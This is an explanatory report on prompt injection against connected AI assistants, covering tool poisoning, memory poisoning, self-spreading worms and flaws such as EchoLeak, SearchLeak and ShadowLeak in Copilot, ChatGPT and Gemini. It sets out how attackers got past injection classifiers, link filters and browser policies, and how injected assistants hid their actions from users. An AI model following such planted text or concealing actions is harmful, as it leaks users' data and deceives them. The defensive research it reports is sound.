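Email is the simplest route, because anyone who knows the address can use it, and the same is true of calendar invitations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents, and Google's Gemini assistants read them when the user asked about meetings, mail or files. In one attack that *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses, an invitation told the assistant to wait until the user typed a word of thanks before opening a link, so the action had no obvious connection with the invitation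 when the user saw it. Fortune (2025) reported that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could redirect the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

An attacker on the web does not need to own the page or know who the victim will be. Dziemian and colleagues placed injections in product reviews, advertisements and comments on code, where outsiders can often write. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that when an agent also navigates pages and chooses tools, such text can steer its actions as well as bias its answers.

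Images can carry instructions too. Software often shrinks a large image before passing it to the model, calculating each new pixel from several old ones. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how to adjust the pixels that count most in this calculation, so that a written instruction appears only in the smaller version, which the user doesn't see. In one demonstration, such an image got Google's command-line assistant to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The assistant's connector settings approved every tool call automatically. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling, or at least showing users the image the model will receive.

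A link can also fill in the user's prompt. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to memory, it can affect answers weeks later. Microsoft found that the results varied between assistants and over time. This one-click attack is a borderline case of indirect injection because the text arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would give it the user's authority.

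### Instructions in tool descriptions

Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. Whoever runs an MCP server writes a plain-language description of each tool, and the application puts it in the model's context window to explain when and how to use the tool. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in that description. *MCPTox* (2025) notes that the attack affects the model's reasoning before any tool has run. The benchmark covered 45 real servers and 20 models, and success rates reached 72.8%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

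Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" with an example tool that was described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions for the model to read private files first, including login keys, pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers, and not mention this to the user. Cursor, a coding assistant, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the confirmation window did not show the keys.

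A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it, because the model reads all the tools' descriptions together. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious tool whose description said that all mail had to go to a certain address. When the user asked Cursor to send an email, it used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that this technique, called shadowing, worked in most of the settings it tested across three coding assistants.

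Reviewing a tool before connecting it gives limited protection. The server's owner can change the tool's description later, and some applications accept the change without asking the user again. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows that the original review can also fail, because a description can contain characters that the model receives but the approval screen does not display.

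In June, Microsoft (2026) illustrated the risk with the example of a finance team that connects an outside service for checking suppliers' bank details. An update changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent also collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the service. The analyst gets a normal answer, and each of the agent's actions is within its permissions. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to a system prompt, and using software to check outgoing tool calls for sensitive data.

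### Commands and false claims

Early injections often bluntly told the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. OpenAI says the most effective ones now look more like scams aimed at people. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, written as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Among routine action items, the email stated that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing, this worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked it to research the day's emails thoroughly. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that attacks succeed more often when their goals resemble ordinary requests.

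Filters have difficulty with such text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a draft supplier agreement. In one version, the colleague says that company policy has already authorised the recipient's assistant to acknowledge receipt, and in the other, only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two Meta classifiers had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the difficulty is that nothing in the email shows whether the policy exists.

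LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open Meta model, often replied to the same emails when the user had asked only for a summary. It replied to 49.8% of the emails that did not claim authority, and a false claim of authority raised that rate only slightly, to 54.0%.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, argue that an injection doesn't have to contain an instruction. They define it as outside text meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. Suppose an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the marketplace's order record. The record lists $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. If the agent pays the higher amount, the buyer has corrupted the task without giving the agent a new one. Zhang and colleagues call this task tampering. If the agent's task were only to report the buyer's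 reasons, a false claim of damage would be misinformation but not an injection.

Their benchmark has 90 cases set in a company office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In each case, the user's request settles the disputed decision or names a record or procedure that does. They kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same, and varied which of the agent's beliefs the planted text tried to change. This gave 1,343 attacks on a single belief and 90 that combined several. The researchers ran these attacks on five models, without protection and with each of seven defences. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, averaged across the models. The last column is for a defence that detects suspicious text and removes it before the agent reads it.

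| Belief the text targets | Example from the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Pay $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
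| The meaning of a record | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several at once | A combination of these | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Without a defence, false claims were not consistently more effective than direct demands. The difference was clearer with the defence on, which stopped most of the demands but far fewer of the false facts and misread records. In two models examined more closely, the defence completely removed 78–85% of the attacks on the goal, but only 26–34% of those on facts or the meaning of a record. The gap remained after the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector.

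Progent, a defence that restricts which tools the agent can use, reduced the overall attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, reduced it to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of the tasks when there was no attack.

These percentages do not predict how often real attacks succeed. The agents were told which record should settle a question, an advantage that real users seldom give them. The attackers also had an advantage, because every attack was paired with a task involving the decision it targeted, which a real outsider cannot arrange. The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, are also older than today's best. The difference between the results for demands and false facts is more informative than the absolute rates, because the harmful outcome was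 the same in both.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 resisted attacks on their goals, they were also least likely to call the text manipulative if it used false facts or misread records. Across all the attacks it resisted, Claude called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for GLM-5. A false statement about a refund looks just like a true one, whereas a command to ignore previous instructions is out of place in almost any supplier's email.

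Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an emailed travel claim that says the head of department has approved it. An assistant will pay forged claims if it always believes such statements and delay real ones if it never does. They argue informally that no fixed rule can avoid both errors. The argument is strongest when the assistant cannot check the claim, whereas in the refund case it could check the order record.

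People face the same difficulty. If Maya had read the salesman's email herself, she might not have known whether the hotel had a comparison desk. But she would have seen that a bidder wanted his rivals' quotes, and she could have asked a colleague. She had no chance to become suspicious because she read only the summary.

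## Why does connecting an assistant to work tools widen the attack surface?

An outsider can reach an unconnected chatbot only through text that its user pastes in, and a successful attack usually produces a bad answer. Connecting the same model to work tools lets more people write text that it reads and puts more private data within its reach. It can also send, change and delete things with the user's own access rights. If it keeps a memory, one injection can affect conversations weeks later. An attacker who deceives the model therefore gains far more, even if the model is no easier to deceive than before.

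### One sentence in three assistants

Suppose the linen salesman plants a sentence in his email to Maya telling the assistant to send him the competing quotes. If Maya uses a plain chatbot, she has to paste the email into the chat, and the chatbot has neither the quotes nor any way to send them. It might describe the linen company too favourably, but no data leaves the hotel.

An assistant that can read Maya's mailbox fetches the email when she asks for a summary, and it can also find the quotes. But it can only show them to Maya, who already has them, so the salesman gains nothing unless the application has a less obvious way to send data out. For example, if the application displays images, the model could write an image address that points to the salesman's website and contains the quotes. The website would receive them when the application tried to load the image.

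If the assistant can also send mail, the sentence can make it email him the quotes directly. The model could be the same in all three cases, and just as likely to follow the sentence, with only the software around it changed.

### Counting the routes

To steal data, an attacker needs a place to plant text, access to private data and a way to get it out. Suppose an assistant reads three sources that outsiders can write to (email, shared documents and web pages), searches four stores of private data (the mailbox, files, the calendar and a customer database) and can send data out in two ways (email and web requests). Any source can combine with any store and any way out, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes. Connecting a fourth source, such as support tickets, adds eight routes, for a total of 32, because an attacker can plant text in a ticket to get data from any of the four stores and send it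 out in either way.

The number of routes doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, because some routes are much harder to use than others. An assistant with one easy route is in more danger than one with 24 that almost never work. The routes also depend on the same model, so making it more resistant can weaken all of them at once. The count is useful mainly because it shows how a connection that looks harmless on its own multiplies what an attacker could already do.

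Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for real tools that could fill each place in such a route. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model and human reviewers flagged 5,666 as potentially risky from their descriptions, and tests in a working assistant confirmed 1,062 of those. Among the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, but only two could do all three.

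Most of the danger therefore comes from combinations. Someone who reviews a web search tool, a file reader and a mail sender one at a time can miss it, because each tool does what it should. Users may also connect more tools than they meant to, since the servers offered an average of nine each. The census covered only servers packaged for easy installation. It shows what the tools can do when a user asks for them by name, but not how often a model would use them for an attacker.

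### The lethal trifecta

If any of the three numbers is zero, no routes are left. This is the idea behind the "lethal trifecta" that Willison introduced in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison warned that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over private data. The official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, combined all three. It could open private code, read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

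Users can easily overlook a source of untrusted content. An email may contain both a formatted version and a plain-text one. In Robb's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* (2025), Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint, an email security company, describes recent attacks in which the two versions were completely different, so an assistant could read instructions that the user never saw.

Links between services can also let outsiders add text to an internal source. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) includes a demonstration by the security researchers Zenity Labs. Many companies connect Zendesk, which handles customer support, to Jira, where developers track their work, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. Zenity Labs put instructions in such a ticket. When a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to look at it, Cursor could search the company's code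 for a secret access token and send it to the attacker's website. Cursor's makers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content, which is hard to do when a stranger's email can become an internal ticket.

The routes by which data can leave are just as hard to spot. Anthropic designed the web tool in its Claude chatbot to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that the model could not make up an address containing private data. Ayush Paul discovered that the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and planted text that got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), the attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic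 has since stopped the tool from following such links. The private data came from Claude's memory of earlier chats, so even a chatbot with no connection to work tools can have all three parts of the trifecta.

Theft of this kind needs all three parts, but other kinds of harm need fewer. Nassi and colleagues used the title of a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini delete a random event from the user's calendar. The attack needed untrusted text and a tool that could change the calendar, but no way to send data out. Misleading the user with a slanted summary takes no tool beyond the one that fetched the email. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing network requests, but as Willison notes, OpenAI warns on the setting's help page that an injection can still make an answer wrong.

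These cases limit what a builder can expect from removing one part of the trifecta, though they don't refute Willison, who was writing about stolen data. Stopping the assistant from sending data out, which Willison considers the easiest part to remove, would protect Maya's quotes but not her calendar. Untrusted text is the only part that all these attacks need, but an assistant that never reads any is not much use for email or research.

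### Acting with the user's rights

An assistant usually opens files and sends mail through the user's account. When the salesman's sentence leads the assistant to send an email, the mail server receives a valid request from Maya's account, with no sign that someone else prompted it, and carries it out.

This is the confused deputy problem, and David C compares prompt injection to it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code so that a computer can run it, recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write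 to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, with no way to state which it was using for a particular request. Hardy's solution was a "capability", which both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. No ordinary user would have one for the billing file, so the trick would fail.

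An assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output for separate purposes, so an engineer could give each the right authority. A model produces a send command from everything in its context window, with no reliable record of whose instructions it is following. David C therefore tells builders to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, an assistant reading the salesman's email could no longer search Maya's mailbox.

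Some assistants have wider rights than the task requires. In one of Willison's examples, a developer using the database service Supabase asks Cursor for the latest support tickets. The connector reads them through an account that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which records. General Analysis found the problem. It described how a customer's ticket could make the assistant read a private table of access tokens, which it did not need for listing tickets, and copy the table into the ticket, where the customer could see it.

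An attacker can turn an assistant into a confused deputy without prompt injection. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Constantin explains in *AI agent security* (2026) that the extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had made the click. Any other extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's mail. This was an ordinary programming mistake, but Claude's access to the mailbox made it serious.

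### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues give the clearest example of several of these changes combining in one widely used product. They rated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant. An attacker needed only the victim's email address. The researchers demonstrated 12 scenarios themselves. Of the other two, someone else had already demonstrated one, a disinformation attack, and the researchers described the other, a worm, without building it.

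| What the injection affects | Scenario and risk rating |
|---|---|
| The current conversation | Offensive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Saved memory | Disinformation (low) |
| The calendar | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
| Devices in the home | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

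All four critical attacks used home devices or apps on the phone. A calendar tool cannot open a window, so the injection had to reach another tool. Gemini's central model passed jobs to specialised agents for services such as the calendar, mail and home devices. Google had partly guarded against this kind of attack by preventing the specialised agents from starting one another and keeping each agent's context private. But the calendar agent's report to the central model included the attacker's text. When the user next typed a word of thanks, the central model told the home agent to open the window. On Android phones, similar invitations made Gemini open Zoom and stream the user's camera, or open a web address containing the titles of six meetings.

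Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) were rated high or above, although Nassi and colleagues report 73%. Each rating combines the worst impact on the user with a "likelihood" score, an average of six factors such as the equipment and skill an attacker needs. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often it works. All but one scenario scored "very likely", so the ratings differ almost entirely because of impact.

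The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers to detect injections. It said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check that the protections worked. In its reply, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

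Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk remaining after adding five protections they chose, such as stricter separation between agents. No scenario then rated above medium. The estimate assumes that an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of expensive processors, inside knowledge of the protections and several months to prepare. These assumptions lower the likelihood score to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack counts as "moderately likely". If an attacker could prepare in less than a month, the score would be about 1.33, and six of the attacks would return to high risk.

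### Memory

An injection normally lasts only as long as the conversation whose context window contains it. But an assistant with a memory saves notes about the user, either when the model calls a memory tool or when a separate program reviews the conversation. The software then puts relevant notes into the context window of later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save a false or malicious note. The attacker needs to reach the assistant only once, and if the injection came in an email, deleting the email does not delete the note. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, models this by adding text to a single tool result and changing nothing afterwards.

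The assistant is also more likely to trust the note in its memory than the email it came from. Agents retrieve long-term memories without checking their source, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), so a stranger's claim can later look like something the user said. For instance, a document might get the assistant to remember that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. This would have no effect until the user next exported a file, which the assistant could then upload to that address.

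*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of this attack on six models. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false notes intended to change an agent's actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. But Claude saved 64.2% of the notes about preferences and beliefs. In later tasks related to a note, the software retrieved it 94–98% of the time, and a retrieved note influenced the agent in 60–89% of cases. In unrelated tasks, the software retrieved the note only 13–18% of the time.

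With all the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in no more than 5% of unrelated ones. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will later ask for, which is not difficult for a routine task such as exporting files. The rates also reflect a determined attacker, because Pulipaka and colleagues had one model repeatedly improve the wording using feedback from another. When they simply put the false note in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved it less than 5% of the time. They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 got the note saved on each. Because they had picked attacks that had already worked, this result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how common it is.

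*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that memory poisoning succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agents, with higher rates for agents that read and write memory more freely. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. One likely reason is that a note about where to upload files contains no obviously harmful command when the assistant saves it. Attackers do not yet seem to use the technique widely. A threat researcher quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says it is mainly demonstrated by security researchers.

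### Injections that spread

An assistant that both reads and writes messages can pass an injection on to other assistants. Greshake and colleagues showed this in a mock application in 2023, and a later study named Morris II measured it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three parts in the text Morris II used: a part that gets the model to prioritize the text, an instruction to copy the text into whatever the model writes, and a harmful task, such as adding private details to the message. The victim's assistant stores the incoming email and later retrieves it as background for a reply. The reply carries the injected text to the next mailbox, where the process can start again.

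The researchers tested this in a closed system on 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one set-up, about one in five messages from a compromised assistant compromised another assistant. At that rate, an assistant that wrote to more than five others would compromise more than one on average, and the worm would grow. This assumes that every recipient uses an equally vulnerable assistant, which is unlikely in ordinary email but more plausible inside one company. In a chain of 20 steps, the text kept copying itself and carrying out its task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and the study did not find such a worm on public email systems.

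Morris II also depended on assistants continuing to retrieve the poisoned email. Newer agents run for long periods and reload instructions and notes from files, which can let a worm persist between messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents a worm that stores itself in such files, so an agent reads it again on its next scheduled run without any human action. The worm spread between different kinds of agent software. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant that people connect to their messaging apps.

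### What still limits the attacker

An injection is dangerous only if the model follows it, and some current models rarely do. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, with automatic screening of actions turned on. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

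Even a deceived assistant is still bound by access controls. If Maya's account cannot open the hotel's payroll, no instruction in the salesman's email can make her assistant open it. This protection does not depend on the model. It fails when the builder gives the connector wider rights than the user has, or when the user can access far more than the job requires.

Read-only tools also reduce the risk. A calendar connector that could not delete events would have stopped one of the attacks on Gemini, and Supabase's read-only setting prevents the assistant from copying tokens into a customer's ticket. But the assistant can still read the tokens, and another tool might send them elsewhere. Read-only access protects least with web tools. Opening a page also sends its address to whoever runs the site, and Paul's attack on Claude used only this method.

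Connected assistants are easier to protect than plain chatbots in one respect, because a tool call names an action and its details in a fixed format, while a program can't easily judge whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. Ordinary software can check the recipient of an email against a list of approved addresses before sending it, and can keep a record either way. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating those that fail, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. These measures work best against actions that look out of place. If the salesman only wants Maya to read that his bid is the cheapest, the log will show that the assistant fetched her mail, as she asked.

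## What have the flaws found in Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT shown?

Since the start of 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger could get private data out of the assistants people use at work. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they usually combined a prompt injection with an ordinary bug in the web software around the model. In ChatGPT and Gemini, a prompt injection sometimes needed only the assistant's own tools to extract the data. The companies have since patched the flaws, and the published reports name no real victims. But many of the fixes blocked only one method of extracting data, and researchers later found others in Copilot.

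### EchoLeak

The best documented flaw is EchoLeak, which Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks it something, it searches their mailbox, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, and adds the results to its context window. Although only employees can question Copilot, anyone can email them. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume an attacker who can do little more than send such an email.

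The email first had to turn up in one of Copilot's searches. If Copilot looks for text close in meaning to the question, an email about one subject will surface only when the victim asks about that subject. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got around this with a long email that covered many workplace topics and repeated its instructions under each. Search software often splits a long text into pieces and indexes them separately, so a question on any of the topics could bring up a piece containing the instructions. The team did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but the email came up for questions on various subjects.

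Microsoft had several safeguards to prevent such an email from leading to a theft. One was a classifier meant to catch injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Copilot also normally cites its sources, which could have led the victim to the email. The researchers added a line asking the reader not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its citations.

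The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, because Copilot could not send email by itself. But it could put the data into a web address, and whoever ran the site would receive the data when a browser opened that address. Microsoft therefore filtered links to outside sites out of Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which allows more than one way of writing a link. The filter caught the common form but missed another, and a victim who clicked a link in that form would have sent the data to the attacker.

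The filter had the same gap for images, which need no click because a browser fetches them as soon as it displays the answer. The remaining obstacle was the content security policy, a website's list of the domains from which the browser may load things. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but many of Microsoft's own were, so the researchers searched those for a service that would fetch another address on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but another in Teams worked without that step. The victim's browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the data in it.

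The attacker could take whatever was in Copilot's context window when it answered, including the conversation so far, the documents it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The email told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item. The attacker had little control over what the employee asked, and a question about a planned takeover might have exposed far more than one about holiday entitlement.

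Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Ravia argues that a new name is useful because engineers could build a specific protection against stack overflows once they had distinguished them from other memory errors. A rule about scope would have one clear advantage over the classifier, because it would not depend on an email sounding malicious. But it would also catch honest mail, such as a supplier's request that a customer check an invoice against last year's contract, because that also refers to data outside the email.

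### The score, the fix and the claim to be first

EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Such flaws usually get a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, based partly on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the victim has to do anything and how much damage can follow. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that makes its own assessments, scored it 7.5 (high). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, both records list the flaw as exploitable over the network with no account and no action by the user.

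Microsoft made some repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, about four months after the report. The fix was on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings in June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because in the final version of the attack the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but the reliability of its assurance depends on the quality of its logs.

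Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from a production system. "Weaponizing" is a strong word for an attack that, as far as anyone knows, only its discoverers carried out. Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and as another instance of the lethal trifecta. Ravia makes a narrower claim to novelty, which is that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or let the attacker take only certain data, and EchoLeak had neither limit.

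*EchoLeak in Microsoft Copilot*, from Varonis, another company that sells data security, objects to the label "zero-click" because the victim still has to prompt Copilot. That is true, but employees who have Copilot prompt it routinely, and the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything in it.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences by whether each would have stopped EchoLeak. They expect that either restricting where the browser may send requests or requiring human approval before outside content is used would prevent a zero-click theft. They expect marking outside text as untrusted, or watching outgoing traffic for sensitive data, to fail if used alone. These ratings are informed guesses. Reddy and Gujral refer at one point to "our tests", but they state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments. They are also inconsistent about barring outside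 email from answers on internal matters. They write that this would have defeated EchoLeak by design, but in their table they mark it as failing to stop the theft.

### Attacks that begin with a link

Varonis found three later flaws in Copilot, and an attack on each could begin with a link. Like the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier, the link opened the assistant with a prewritten prompt. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop it.

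Reprompt, which became public in January 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat. The link contained only the first instruction, and the attacker used each answer to produce the next instruction. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that this hid the real purpose from the user and any monitoring software on the user's computer. An administrator who examined the link afterwards could not have told from it what had been taken. Other companies had already examined the same kind of link in ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity.

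Varonis then tried the technique on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that it worked there too, which surprised the researchers because business products are supposed to have extra protection. The flaw, CVE-2026-42824, became public in June 2026. After a single click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address.

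To prevent this, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's output so that the browser would treat it as plain text and not load any images. But it wrapped the output only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as Copilot generated it. The browser had already requested the image by the time the safeguard took effect. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

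As in EchoLeak, the content security policy should still have blocked the request, but a Microsoft service provided a way around it. The policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address it was given. The victim's browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server. Getting someone else's server to make a request in this way is called server-side request forgery, a type of flaw known for more than a decade.

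Varonis lists salary data, acquisition plans and account takeovers among the possible consequences. Its published example took only an email title, though a title that contains a login code can be enough for an account takeover. Varonis inferred the longer list from what Copilot can search, which is reasonable because an attacker could have used the same kind of instruction to request other data.

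The third flaw, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), followed in August 2026. Varonis found it largely by talking to Copilot. When Copilot declined a request, it explained why, and the researchers used each explanation to decide what to try next. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis calls this "meta-hacking". Copilot may invent such explanations, but here they led to a link that made it run a prompt as soon as someone clicked.

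An attacker could reach what the victim had told Copilot during their sessions. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the same prompt could also collect data from those. CoSnitch also included memory poisoning. When asked to summarize a web page, Copilot could save instructions from the page to the user's memory, where they survived a change of password or device. Varonis said they persisted forever, but according to United Nations University, users could remove them by reviewing and resetting Copilot's memory. Few people would think to do that after reading a summary of a web page.

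### ChatGPT's research agent

ChatGPT's Deep Research is an agent that reads sources and then writes a report. Researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on it while it was connected to Gmail and could browse the web. They sent an email with visually hidden instructions to look for sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address that included what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that a company would have had trouble noticing because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request carrying the data never passed through the user's browser or the company's network.

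EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed the victim's browser to load an image, which a strict enough browser policy would have prevented. No browser policy could have stopped ShadowLeak, and it needed no equivalent of the Teams or Bing flaw because visiting web pages was part of the agent's job. The researchers reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

The calendar attack on Gemini described earlier, which stole meeting titles, also relied on Gemini's ordinary ability to open a web address. Google responded with broader measures than a patch to one feature.

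### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team had found EchoLeak as Aim Security, before the network security company Cato Networks bought it. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the three as zero-click attacks that start with an email. ReLeak was a demonstration by researchers, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) appeared under a headline that called it a "campaign". Microsoft had patched all three flaws before publication, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

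The researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. The emails got past Microsoft's injection classifier, as EchoLeak's had. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not carry out blunt commands, but instructions that looked like legitimate requests could mislead it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* outlines how each of the three attacks then sent the data out by a different route. One put the data into an image address that Bing fetched. Another had Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. When Copilot saved the file, Microsoft's background software opened the link, possibly after the chat had ended. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, a closed environment where it can run small programs. According to Microsoft's documentation,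 programs there could not make outgoing connections, but the researchers found a way to send data directly to an outside server.

Each of the three worked independently, so the researchers didn't need to run them together, and they didn't. If one route out was blocked, an attacker could have tried another.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "zero" clicks means the victim only had to use the assistant normally. Times to fix run from the first private report to the final patch.

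| Case | Product | Entry point | Clicks | Data at risk | From report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Zero | Chat history and retrieved emails, files and chats | About 4 months (January to May 2025) | None |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Zero | Connected Gmail inbox | 1 to 2 months (June to early August 2025) | None |
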